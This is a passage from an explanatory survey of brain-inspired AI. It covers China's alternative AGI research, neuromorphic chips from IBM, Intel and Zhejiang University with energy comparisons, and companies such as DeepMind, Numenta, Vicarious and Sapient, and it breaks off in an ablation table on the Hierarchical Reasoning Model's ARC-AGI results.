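They also offer a version for ordinary processors that uses 8-bit numbers and no spikes. It runs 2.52 times as fast as the original Qwen at 250,000 tokens. The spiking version is for future brain-like chips. In a simulated circuit, it used 46 to 48 percent less power than a conventional 8-bit design, a much smaller saving than the 85 percent the first paper had calculated for 8-bit arithmetic. Its accuracy fell by 0.69 percent. The second paper's case for spikes is more modest and better supported, but there is still no measurement on a real chip.

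### Is China taking another route to AGI?

Researchers at CSET argue that programmes like these could give China an advantage over the United States. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes American AI as a "monoculture" in which companies have bet almost everything on language models. According to the report, China invests in language models too, but its government also supports other approaches. If language models fail to reach AGI, American companies may struggle to change course. The report compares this to the solar panel market, which China came to dominate after early state investment.

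Much of the evidence consists of statements by leading Chinese scientists. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, says that making existing models bigger cannot produce AGI. He compares China's work on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation is building a general AI platform from spiking neural networks, and believes people can create truly meaningful AI only by copying the brain's structure and mechanisms. Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, lists brain emulation as one of three possible routes to AGI.

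These people are influential, and their views have reached official policy. In May 2023 Beijing's city government called for research on how neurons connect and process information, to inspire new artificial neural networks. In March 2024 a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said China must explore several paths to general AI.

But the same sources also show that language models are important in China. Four of the first five items in the relevant section of Beijing's 2023 plan concern large models, and brain-inspired AI shares the fifth with robotics and other new approaches. More than 90 companies in one Beijing district were developing large models. Tang Jie, one of the scientists quoted in the report on learning from biology, founded the language-model company Zhipu and thinks scaling can continue much further.

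The report's survey of research papers is weaker evidence than the policy documents. Hannas and colleagues searched for Chinese papers that discuss both general AI and language models, kept 63 and highlighted 24 as examples. This method can show that Chinese researchers are looking for alternatives, but not how many, or whether the share is higher than in the West. Several of the 24 papers are about improving language models, for instance through better prompts or more efficient fine-tuning. Only three have "brain-inspired" in the title. The earlier CSET review of Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 found that most were about routine applications of AI, and a significant minority were about technologies that might lead to AGI.

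The report does not compare budgets either, although its argument about a diversified portfolio depends on them. Other accounts suggest that the portfolio leans heavily towards language models. The consultancy Sinolytics calls large models the dominant technological path to AGI in China. Triolo and Schaefer's *China’s Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* counted China among the countries with the most language model developers. A later CSET report, Hannas, Chang and Chou's *Wuhan’s AI Development* (2025), acknowledges that large models account for a significant part of China's AI investment.

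The report on Wuhan also describes alternatives to language models that have little to do with the brain. The Institute of Automation and the technology company Huawei are putting AI into the city's factories and services, while a group linked to Peking University is building a simulator of social life for use in government. Both groups expect AI to learn from contact with a real or simulated environment. Neuroscience is another path, linked to the Wuhan work mostly because two brain-science centres are in the same development zone. The Institute of Automation also helped to build Zidong Taichu, a large model with a claimed 100 billion parameters that runs in Wuhan's AI computing centre.

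SpikingBrain fits the same pattern. Its creators converted an ordinary language model from Alibaba and trained it on another 150 billion tokens. Alibaba's model had already learned from 18 trillion, 120 times as many. The Chinese state does support brain-inspired research, but in this case the research improves on the dominant technology and does not replace it.

Political control gives the Chinese state another reason to support alternatives. Zhu wants to build values into an AI system from the beginning, and Hannas and colleagues argue that this appeals to a government worried about models whose output it cannot reliably censor. In January 2025, however, Zhu was still urging Chinese industry to move away from the American focus on data and computing power, in an interview that Yuan (2025) summarises in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. This suggests that industry had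 not yet done so.

Analysts disagree about whether AGI is the state's goal. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, calls it a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that American companies are racing toward AGI, while China has long-term development goals. According to Sinolytics, the central government has not formally adopted AGI as a goal, but the Party's Politburo stressed its importance in April 2023. Some of the confusion arises because the usual Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which would include today's chatbots.

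A separate Chinese route still has supporters. In May 2026, a commentary in Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) claimed that leading researchers were quietly abandoning the pursuit of scale and that China was preparing for a "post-language-model era". But a month earlier, the Institute of Automation had again used one of Alibaba's language models as the starting point for its newest brain-inspired model.

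## 2011–2026: Brain-like chips from IBM, Intel and their rivals

A neuromorphic chip is a processor whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, usually with memory next to the circuits that calculate. The American engineer Carver Mead popularised the idea in the 1980s. Since 2011, IBM, Intel and several universities have built large digital versions, and the biggest machines now hold one to two billion simple neurons. These machines need far less power than the supercomputers that ran IBM's earlier simulations, but companies still train and run nearly all their AI models on GPUs, the graphics processors that NVIDIA sells.

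### Why engineers copy the brain's hardware

An ordinary computer stores its data in one place and calculates in another. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip can take more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it, and a large neural network has billions of numbers to fetch. In a brain, each synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it, so the strength doesn't have to be fetched from elsewhere. Designers of neuromorphic chips imitate this by dividing the memory into small blocks and placing each block beside the circuits that use it.

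These chips also copy the brain's sparse activity. Most neurons do not fire in any given millisecond, so a circuit that computes only when spikes arrive does little work. If 1 percent of neurons fire, the chip only has to look up the synapses of that 1 percent. A processor that multiplies whole tables of numbers normally does the same work whether or not the numbers are zero.

### One spike through a core

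Darwin3, a chip from Zhejiang University in eastern China, shows how this works in practice. It has 575 small processing units, or cores, each of which can represent up to 4,096 neurons. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Darwin3*, describe what happens when a spike reaches one of them:

1. The spike arrives as a small packet of data. It carries an address and no voltage.
2. The core looks up the address in a table of incoming connections, which lists the neurons the spike reaches and the strength of each synapse. It adds each strength to the input of the neuron concerned.
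3. When the time step ends, the core updates its neurons one after another, using the same arithmetic circuit for all of them.
4. If a neuron's voltage has passed the threshold, the core resets it and registers a new spike.
5. The core looks up the neuron's targets in a table of outgoing connections, writes their addresses on new packets and hands these to a router, which passes them across the chip.

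The update in step 3 replaces the differential equation of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a multiplication and an addition. Take the neuron from the introduction, with a time constant of 20 ms, a constant input of 20 mV and a threshold 15 mV above rest. If v is the voltage above rest and each step lasts 1 ms, the rule is

v(t+1) = 0.95 v(t) + 1

The voltage first passes 15 mV at the 28th step, which agrees with the exact answer of about 28 ms. Darwin3 needs four clock cycles for this kind of update. At 333 million cycles a second, 4,096 updates take about 0.05 ms, excluding the time to load and store the values. One circuit can therefore simulate thousands of neurons in real time.

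The chip is idle less often than descriptions of neuromorphic hardware usually suggest. Step 2 happens only when a spike arrives, but the core runs step 3 for every neuron at every time step, whether or not the neuron received input.

### TrueNorth and the European machines

DARPA started its SyNAPSE programme in 2008 to develop electronics that could be scaled up to the size of a brain. Modha's group at IBM produced test cores in 2011 and the full TrueNorth chip in August 2014. TrueNorth has 4,096 of the cores that IBM had simulated in Compass, which gives it about a million neurons and 268 million one-bit synapses. It used 63 milliwatts while detecting objects in a video, according to the team's paper in *Science*. It could not learn, so engineers had to train a network on another computer and load the result onto the chip.

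SpiNNaker, which Steve Furber's group built at the University of Manchester, uses ordinary ARM processors, the kind found in mobile phones, and runs the neuron model in software. The full machine reached a million processor cores in 2018 and was meant to run up to a billion simple neurons in real time. Researchers can change the equations whenever they like, but this flexibility makes the machine use more energy. Ma and colleagues list 11.3 nanojoules for each synaptic operation (the delivery of one spike through one synapse), over 400 times TrueNorth's 26 picojoules. *Robust and efficient enriched representation with intrinsic neuronal heterogeneity* (2024) explains that the successor, SpiNNaker 2, from Manchester and the Technical University of Dresden, keeps the general-purpose processors. A test version needed about 10 picojoules per synaptic operation.

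BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, represents each neuron with an analogue circuit instead of calculating its voltage. The circuit has a real voltage that rises, leaks and resets much as the equation prescribes. Because the circuits are tiny, those in the second version, which has 512 neurons per chip, run about a thousand times faster than living neurons. This speed is useful for studying slow processes such as learning. But no two analogue circuits are manufactured exactly alike, so users have to calibrate them.

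### Intel's Hala Point

Intel announced its first Loihi chip in 2017. It had up to 131,000 neurons, and its synapses could change with activity. Loihi 2, which followed in 2021, can hold about a million neurons and lets users program the neuron model.

In April 2024 Intel delivered Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven, to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States (Intel, 2024). It contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel compares the number of neurons to the number in an owl's brain, but says it did not design the machine to model brains. Sandia planned to use it for scientific computing.

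Intel's main efficiency claim is that Hala Point performs more than 15 trillion operations a second per watt on conventional neural networks, up to a total of 20 quadrillion a second. The test network had 14,784 layers and performed no useful task, since its input was random noise. Intel had also removed nine-tenths of the network's connections, and only a tenth of its neurons were active at a time. The machine can process 380 trillion synapses a second, about a fiftieth of 20 quadrillion, so most of the advertised operations seem to be ones it skipped. Skipping unnecessary operations does improve efficiency, but only for networks that have them.

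### Tianjic and the Darwin series

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing described their Tianjic chip in *Nature* in 2019. The chip has 156 cores and about 40,000 neurons, and can run both spiking neural networks and ordinary ones. They used it to steer a riderless bicycle that balanced, avoided obstacles and obeyed spoken commands.

Zhejiang University has focused on size. In 2020 it introduced Darwin Mouse, a computer with more than 100 million neurons. Its third-generation chip, Darwin3, has 2.35 million neurons, over twice as many as Loihi 2. In August 2025 the university unveiled Darwin Monkey, a computer with 960 of these chips in 15 servers. The university says it has more than 2 billion neurons and typically uses 2,000 watts. According to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025), it has over 100 billion synapses.

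The university says the neuron count approaches that of a macaque. The comparison holds only for the cortex, because a macaque's whole brain has about 6 billion neurons.

The group has also tackled the slow connections between chips. In *DarwinWafer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) mounted 64 Darwin3 chips on a single silicon disc 30 cm across, where signals travel shorter distances than on a circuit board. The wafer has 150 million neurons and 6.4 billion synapses, and they measured its power use at 99.7 watts.

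They demonstrated it with simulations of a zebrafish brain and a mouse brain. The mouse model has 9.5 million neurons, about a seventh of the real number, and runs across 32 chips. The team compared the simulated wiring with the animal's and found a correlation of 0.896 for the fish and 0.645 for the mouse (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation measures how well the chips hold a wiring diagram. The team did not compare the simulated activity with recordings, so the result tests capacity and is weak evidence about the brain.

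### How far the machines are from 20 watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Hala Point uses 2,600 watts for 1.15 billion neurons, or 2.3 millionths of a watt per neuron. At that rate, a machine with the brain's 86 billion neurons would need 194,000 watts, about 9,700 times as much as the brain. Darwin Monkey uses 2,000 watts for 2 billion neurons, so a brain-sized version would need 86,000 watts, or 4,300 times as much as the brain.

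The comparison changes if one counts synapses. The table assumes that a human brain has 100 trillion.

| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Scaled to 86 billion neurons | Scaled to 100 trillion synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, 2014 (one chip) | 1 million | 268 million | 0.063 W | 5 kW | 24 kW |
| Hala Point, 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 2,600 W (maximum) | 194 kW | 2.0 MW |
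| DarwinWafer, 2025 | 150 million | 6.4 billion | 100 W | 57 kW | 1.6 MW |
| Darwin Monkey, 2025 | 2 billion | 100 billion | 2,000 W (typical) | 86 kW | 2.0 MW |

Comparing neuron counts makes the chips look closer to the brain than they are. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, while a human brain has more than a thousand. Both machines use about 100,000 times as much power per synapse as the brain. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the brain has 10^15 synapses, which would make the gap ten times wider. The chips' neurons are also much simpler than real ones.

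Scaling up linearly also assumes that 75 Hala Points would work together as efficiently as one. But Zhu and colleagues write that communication between separately packaged chips is several orders of magnitude worse than communication within a chip, and cancels most of the energy savings as a system grows.

In other ways the comparison understates the machines' efficiency. Intel's 2,600 watts for Hala Point is a maximum, and the company says the machine can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a brain. If it draws full power at that speed, each simulated second takes a twentieth of the energy, and the gap per neuron shrinks from 9,700 times to about 490 times. The brain's 20 watts also exclude the energy used by the heart and lungs that supply it. TrueNorth looks better than its successors partly because its figure covers only the chip, which ran slowly and had the simplest possible synapses.

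The method most favorable to the chips counts only the energy used to process spikes. DarwinWafer uses 4.9 picojoules per synaptic operation. If each of 100 trillion synapses passed one spike a second, that would come to 490 watts, about 25 times the brain's power. This excludes the energy the chips use while idle. The wafer's published figures are also hard to reconcile, because its peak of 64 trillion operations a second would take 314 watts at 4.9 picojoules each, but its reported power is 100 watts. The brain is far more efficient by every method, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on what one counts.

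### Tests against ordinary processors

Intel says that systems using its neuromorphic chip Loihi can run some AI tasks with 100 times less energy than conventional processors, and up to 50 times faster. Outside tests confirm large energy savings on small tasks, but many compare the chip with a CPU, a general-purpose processor, rather than a GPU.

*Dynamic* energy is the energy a machine uses for a task beyond what it would use when idle. *A Long Short-Term Memory for AI Applications in Spike-based Neuromorphic Hardware* (2021) describes the usual way to measure it, which is to subtract idle power from total power. This isolates the energy used by the calculation, but a robot's battery has to supply the idle power too. In *Spiking Neural Network on Neuromorphic Hardware for Energy-Efficient Unidimensional SLAM* (2019), a board with eight Loihi chips used 100 times less dynamic power than a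 CPU on a simplified robot-mapping task, but only four times less power when idle. The saving for the whole system is therefore between 4 and 100 times, depending on how busy it is.

A test that includes a GPU gives more modest results. For *Neuromorphic force-control in an industrial task* (2024), researchers trained a small network to control the force of a robot arm, and compared the cost of each decision:

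| Processor | Dynamic energy per decision | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | 3,800 microjoules | 1.4 ms |
| GPU | A few hundred microjoules (approximate) | 2.0 ms |
| Loihi 2 | 53 microjoules | 1.5 ms |

Loihi 2 used about 70 times less energy than the CPU and several times less than the GPU, but it was no faster than the CPU. The GPU's energy figure is rough because the researchers took it from earlier work on a different GPU from the one they timed.

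Brain simulation ought to suit these chips best, but the results vary enormously. *Mapping and Validating a Point Neuron Model on Intel's Neuromorphic Hardware Loihi* (2021) reports that the first Loihi took up to 109 seconds to simulate half a second of activity in 10,000 neurons, over 200 times slower than real time. The chip used no more than 5.7 watts, but the long run time increased the total energy it consumed.

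Loihi 2 did much better in a test that simulated the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) compares the chip with the simulation program NEURON running on a Jetson, a small NVIDIA computer. Loihi 2 was 514 times faster on the smallest version of the model and 1,211 times faster on the full one. The gap widened because Loihi 2's running time hardly rose as the model grew. It also used less than a two-thousandth of the energy on the full model. Nearly all of that saving came from finishing sooner, since the chip drew a little over half as much power as the Jetson. The comparison does not show what a GPU could do with software written for the purpose, because NEURON is a general tool for detailed biological models. A worm's 300 neurons would also leave most of a GPU unused.

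### Why GPUs still lead

Spiking networks are hard to train. Engineers train ordinary networks by backpropagation, which calculates how a slight change in each connection would alter the error, then adjusts all the connections to reduce it. But a spiking neuron either fires or does not. If a small change brings its voltage closer to the threshold without crossing it, the output stays the same, so backpropagation gets no information about how to adjust the connections. Researchers get around this by treating the neuron's response as smooth during training, or by training an ordinary network and converting it. Either way, they usually do this work on GPUs and use the neuromorphic chip only to run the finished network.

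Training on the chip with rules closer to biology gives weaker results. Ma and colleagues taught a small network on Darwin3 to recognise handwritten digits using a reward-guided form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, and it got 96.0 percent right. A larger network, trained conventionally and then converted for the chip, reached 99.79 percent. The difference in size explains some of the gap, but recognising handwritten digits is also among the easiest tests in AI.

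Software is another obstacle. NVIDIA released its programming platform, CUDA, in 2007, and the most popular AI libraries are written for it. Programmers of neuromorphic chips have to divide a network among hundreds of cores with limited memory, often with tools that work on only one family of chips. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that hardware like theirs won't reach its potential without mature software, including better ways to place large networks on the hardware.

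The biggest problem for neuromorphic chips may be that they are poorly suited to the kind of AI that has succeeded. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers in which few entries are zero, so a chip designed to skip inactive neurons has little to skip. GPUs also move less data per input by fetching each connection strength once and applying it to a whole batch of inputs. Intel points out that batching causes delays when data arrive continuously, for instance from a camera. Neuromorphic chips therefore look most promising for sensors and robots, which handle one input at a time and often run on batteries.

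Memory next to the circuits also takes up space on the chip. Darwin3 holds about 100 million synapses, so a language model with 7 billion parameters would need some 70 chips at one parameter per synapse, and a model with a trillion parameters would need 10,000. A single data-centre GPU can hold the smaller model. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) reports running a language model on Intel's hardware, but the model had an unusual design that avoids matrix multiplication, and each of its 24 blocks ran on a separate chip.

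### New designs without spikes

IBM itself gave up spikes in its next chip, NorthPole, which Modha's group described in *Science* in October 2023. NorthPole still places memory beside computation, with 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory on the chip, but it does ordinary arithmetic with low-precision numbers. In IBM's tests on a standard image-recognition network, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with comparable manufacturing technology. The chip can run networks but cannot train them, and a network that does not fit into its memory has to be split over several chips. NorthPole's performance suggests that much of the energy saving comes from placing memory close to computation, and that engineers can get this saving without imitating neurons' spikes.

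A chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences calculates inside the memory itself. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reported the team's speed claim in July. The chip stores values as the electrical conductance of tiny cells, which drifts over time. Engineers normally treat this drift as a defect, but the team used it to carry out part of the calculation. The claimed speedup applies to a single task, reconstructing the folded surface of a patient's brain from medical images. According to Newsbeast's *Κινεζικό έξυπνο τσιπ χαρτογραφεί τον εγκέφαλο 478 φορές ταχύτερα*, the chip does this in under half a second, between 50 and 478 times faster than systems using NVIDIA's A100. The A100 is a general-purpose chip from 2020, so a newer chip built for this one task should be faster at it.

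The most expensive bet on new hardware is Unconventional AI, an American start-up that Naveen Rao founded in 2025. Rao has a doctorate in neuroscience and had already sold two AI companies, one to Intel for about $400 million and one to Databricks for $1.3 billion. In December 2025, before Unconventional AI had a product, investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed and Jeff Bezos put $475 million into it at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Rao wants to make AI chips that are 1,000 times more energy efficient than today's. *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 ‘언컨벤셔널 AI’* (최, 2026) reports his argument that the brain runs on 20 watts because of physics, so engineers should be able to match it. The brain proves that such efficiency is possible, but not that silicon can reach it or that Rao's design is the way to do so.

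That design uses oscillators, circuits that repeat a signal at a regular rhythm. Unconventional AI's *Un-0* describes the company's first model, released in June 2026, as a system of Kuramoto oscillators. In its standard form, the Kuramoto equation for oscillator i is

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j K_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)

Here θ_i is oscillator i's phase, or position in its cycle, ω_i is its natural speed, and K_ij sets how strongly oscillator j pulls it forwards or backwards. Un-0 starts with random phases, lets the oscillators influence one another for a while and decodes the final phases into a picture. In a physical chip, the circuits would settle into the answer without anyone calculating it, much as the voltages in BrainScaleS follow the neuron equation.

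No such chip exists yet. Un-0 runs on ordinary processors that simulate between 1,024 and 16,384 oscillators (Deutscher, *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*, 2026), so it saves no energy. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model* compares Un-0's results to those of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the released versions make pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels, and Stable Diffusion's standard image has 64 times as many pixels. Un-0 shows that coupled oscillators can learn to produce images. The thousandfold energy saving is still a projection, and in June the company gave no date for commercial hardware. On 26 October 2026 it announced that it was buying NeuReality, an Israeli chip start-up, to speed up development (The Algemeiner, *Unconventional AI Buys Israeli Chip Startup NeuReality to Speed Product Development*, 2026).

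## 2010–2026: Companies building AI on ideas from the brain

Some companies have looked to the brain for algorithms instead of circuits. A new algorithm can run on ordinary processors, so a small team can test it without building a chip. The best known is DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Hassabis had recently completed a neuroscience doctorate on memory and imagination. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million.

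### DeepMind and the replay of memories

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues argued that AI companies should study the brain because very few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine are likely to work, and the brain is the only one known to work. They expected neuroscience to suggest new algorithms and to help researchers choose among existing ones. If an algorithm already used in AI turned out to be central to the brain as well, they thought further work on it would probably be worthwhile.

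DeepMind's researchers wanted to know what the brain computes and by what procedure, and considered the biological parts that carry it out less relevant. Research of this kind therefore has little need for a detailed simulation of brain tissue. The researchers contrasted their approach with Blue Brain and neuromorphic chips.

Their main example of an idea that AI successfully borrowed from the brain is experience replay. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can store an event after a single exposure. During sleep and rest, its neurons repeat patterns of activity from the event, and the neocortex gradually learns the information. A theory from 1995 explains why a brain might need both systems. A neural network that learns one task after another tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and mixing old memories with new ones reduces the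 forgetting.

DeepMind used replay in the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned Atari video games from the picture on the screen. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. The program takes the last four frames as its situation and picks the action with the highest estimated value. It sometimes acts at random instead, always at the start of training and one time in ten after the first million frames.
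2. It stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a memory that holds the most recent million frames.
3. It draws 32 stored experiences at random.
4. For each one, it calculates a target and adjusts the network to bring its estimate closer to it.

The target is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. If r is 1, γ is 0.99 and the best action in the next situation has an estimated value of 5, the target is 5.95. A network that had estimated 5 for the current action would raise that estimate slightly.

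At each step, the program adds one experience to its memory and draws 32 at random, so it uses each experience about 32 times on average before discarding it. Random drawing also breaks up long runs of similar frames. Without it, a program that currently preferred moving left would train mostly on the left side of the screen, and its errors could reinforce themselves.

Mnih and colleagues used the same design and settings for all seven games they tried, and their program beat every earlier method on six and a human expert on three. In a 2015 paper in *Nature*, DeepMind extended the work to 49 games and reported that the average score in Breakout fell from 317 to 10 without replay. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) describes a version that replays important experiences more often. This version did better than random replay on 41 of the 49 games.

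Replay clearly worked, but it may not have come from neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of the brain's memory systems directly inspired it. Mnih and colleagues credit earlier work on reinforcement learning and justify replay by its statistical advantages. *Prioritized Experience Replay* traces it to Long-Ji Lin in 1992, three years before the theory that Hassabis and colleagues cite. Brain research may still have encouraged DeepMind to revive the technique. Hassabis and colleagues also liken the prioritised version to the hippocampus's apparent preference for rewarding events, but the comparison is loose. The algorithm favours experiences for which the network's estimate was furthest from the target, regardless of the size of the reward.

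Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017, has a closer link to biology. Microscope studies had found that learning enlarges some of the tiny spines on a neuron's dendrites, and that these spines persist while the animal learns other things. The algorithm protects a network's important connections in a similar way. When a network that has learned task A goes on to task B, the algorithm minimises

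error on B + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i is the strength of connection i, w_i* is its strength after task A, F_i measures how much task A depends on it, and λ sets the overall level of protection. Each connection is held near its old value as if by a spring. The penalty for changing a connection with F_i = 10 is ten times the penalty for changing one with F_i = 1 by the same amount. The idea of protecting some connections more than others came from biology, but the formula for F_i comes from statistics.

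Ideas also travelled from DeepMind to neuroscience. In 2017 the company's researchers improved their game-playing programs by having them predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. In 2020, working with neuroscientists at Harvard, they reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ from one another in the way such an algorithm would require.

### Numenta and Vicarious

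*What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) names Numenta and Vicarious as companies founded on principles similar to DeepMind's. Both relied more heavily on a single theory of the cortex than DeepMind did.

Jeff Hawkins, who had designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded Numenta in California in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George. The founders and a few private investors provided most of its money. Hawkins believed that the neocortex repeats one basic circuit almost everywhere, so anyone who understood the circuit could build intelligence from copies of it. Numenta's early software learned sequences. Each input corresponded to a group of simulated cells, and the earlier inputs determined which cell in the group became active. The software could therefore distinguish the B in ABC from the B in XBY and predict C after the first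 and Y after the second. Numenta used it to find unusual patterns in streams of data, such as the load on a server.

Hawkins later proposed the Thousand Brains Theory, which holds that each of the neocortex's roughly 150,000 columns learns complete models of objects. In this theory, a column connected to one fingertip records which features are at which locations on a cup. One finger has to move around to identify the cup, but several fingers can identify it in a single grasp because their columns combine their possible matches to find the object that fits them all.

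In 2024 Numenta started the Thousand Brains Project to turn the theory into open-source software, with about $2.7 million over two years from the Gates Foundation. The project later became an independent non-profit. Its first system, Monty, moves simulated sensors over objects and combines the votes of several learning modules. The project's own researchers tested it on 77 household objects and reported that it learns quickly and does not forget earlier objects. Ordinary neural networks are weak in both areas, but 77 objects is a small set, and the results don't show whether the approach would work for language or general reasoning. Numenta itself had meanwhile moved towards mainstream AI, and by 2023 it was selling software to run language models faster on Intel processors.

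George left Numenta and founded Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in 2010. They promised a computer that would think like a person, and raised money from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and others. In 2013 Vicarious announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites displayed to block automated programs. The details appeared in *Science* four years later. The software, called a recursive cortical network, represented the outline of a letter separately from its surface and used feedback to work out which edges belonged to which letter. It read 66.6 percent of the puzzles in Google's reCAPTCHA after training on far fewer images than rival deep-learning systems needed.

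That was a real gain in data efficiency, but the task was narrow and Google had already started to retire it. Vicarious turned to robots for warehouses and factories. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, bought the company for about $100 million, less than its investors had put in. George and some of his researchers joined DeepMind, which Alphabet also owned.

### Why transformers overtook them

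Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 to translate text. Its design takes little from the brain beyond the artificial neuron. It has a distant connection to neuroscience, which Hassabis and colleagues credit with inspiring the attention mechanisms in earlier AI systems, including translation programs. But an animal's visual attention moves from one place to another, whereas a transformer compares all the tokens in a passage at once.

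Transformers were well suited to GPUs because they can process every position in a text in parallel during training, while a recurrent network has to process the text in order. Transformers also learn by predicting the next token, so they can train on any text without people labeling it. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the errors of such models fell predictably with more parameters, data and computing power. Companies could then estimate how much a bigger model would reduce errors before training it. Numenta and Vicarious had no comparable trend to show investors, and they had designed much of their systems' structure by hand for objects and outlines.

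Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in 2019 that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Results over the next few years supported his argument. Numenta and Vicarious were right that people learn from far less data than machines do, but this mattered little commercially while text was abundant. Like its competitors, DeepMind changed its approach, and its main product today, Gemini, is a transformer.

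### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Interest in brain-inspired algorithms revived in 2025. In June, Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company that had raised about $22 million in seed funding, published a small network for solving puzzles. Its design, described in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), draws on the idea that higher areas of the cortex work slowly and guide faster, lower areas through feedback. The model (HRM) has 27 million parameters, less than 0.5% as many as a 7-billion-parameter language model.

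HRM consists of a slow module, H, and a fast module, L. Each keeps a list of numbers, its state, which it updates repeatedly:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) once every T steps

Here x is the puzzle. A recurrent network's state usually stops changing much after a few steps. In HRM, each update of the slow module gives the fast module a new starting point, so computation continues for longer. With the standard settings, each pass contains four fast updates and two slow ones, and produces a draft answer. A small extra output then determines whether the model stops or feeds the states into another pass. The limit is 16 passes, or 64 fast and 32 slow updates.

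Wang and colleagues also avoided backpropagation through time, the usual method for training recurrent networks, which stores every intermediate state. They call it biologically implausible and calculate the adjustment to the network's weights from the final states only. The exact calculation contains the series 1 + J + J² + …, where J describes how strongly one state affects the next, and they keep only the first term. If J were a single number, 0.5, the series would sum to 2 and the first term would be 1, so the adjustment would have the right direction but half the size.

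Both modules are made of identical transformer blocks, the technology HRM was supposed to improve on. The arrangement of the parts and some of the reasons for the training method are based on the brain.

As evidence of a deeper resemblance, Wang and colleagues measured how many independent directions each module's activity varies in. If λ_1, λ_2 and so on are the amounts of variation in each direction, the participation ratio is

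PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

The ratio equals 1 if all the variation lies in one direction, and 10 if it is spread evenly over ten. After training on Sudoku, the slow module had a ratio of 90, three times the fast module's 30. In the mouse cortex, higher areas have 2.25 times the ratio of lower ones. Both modules had a ratio of about 41 in an untrained copy, so training clearly produced the difference. But many systems could have a difference of about this size, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

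### The score and where it came from

HRM became famous for its result on ARC-AGI-1, a test that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 40.3 percent, compared with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

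HRM's score was not directly comparable with the other two because it came from the public puzzles, while theirs came from the official leaderboard, which uses hidden ones. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that HRM solved 32 percent of the hidden puzzles, slightly below o3-mini-high. The foundation considered the drop on the high side of normal variation and did not find the collapse it would expect from a model fitted too closely to the public set. It called 32 percent impressive for such a small model, but did not consider HRM's 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 meaningful progress.

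The foundation's researchers then changed one part of the system at a time and measured the effect on the public puzzles, an approach called ablation:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two modules | Falls by about 5 points at most |
| Two passes instead of one | Rises by 13 points |
| Eight passes instead of one | Doubles |
| Training only on the 400 test tasks, without 560 others | Falls from 41 to 31 percent |
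| 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost unchanged |

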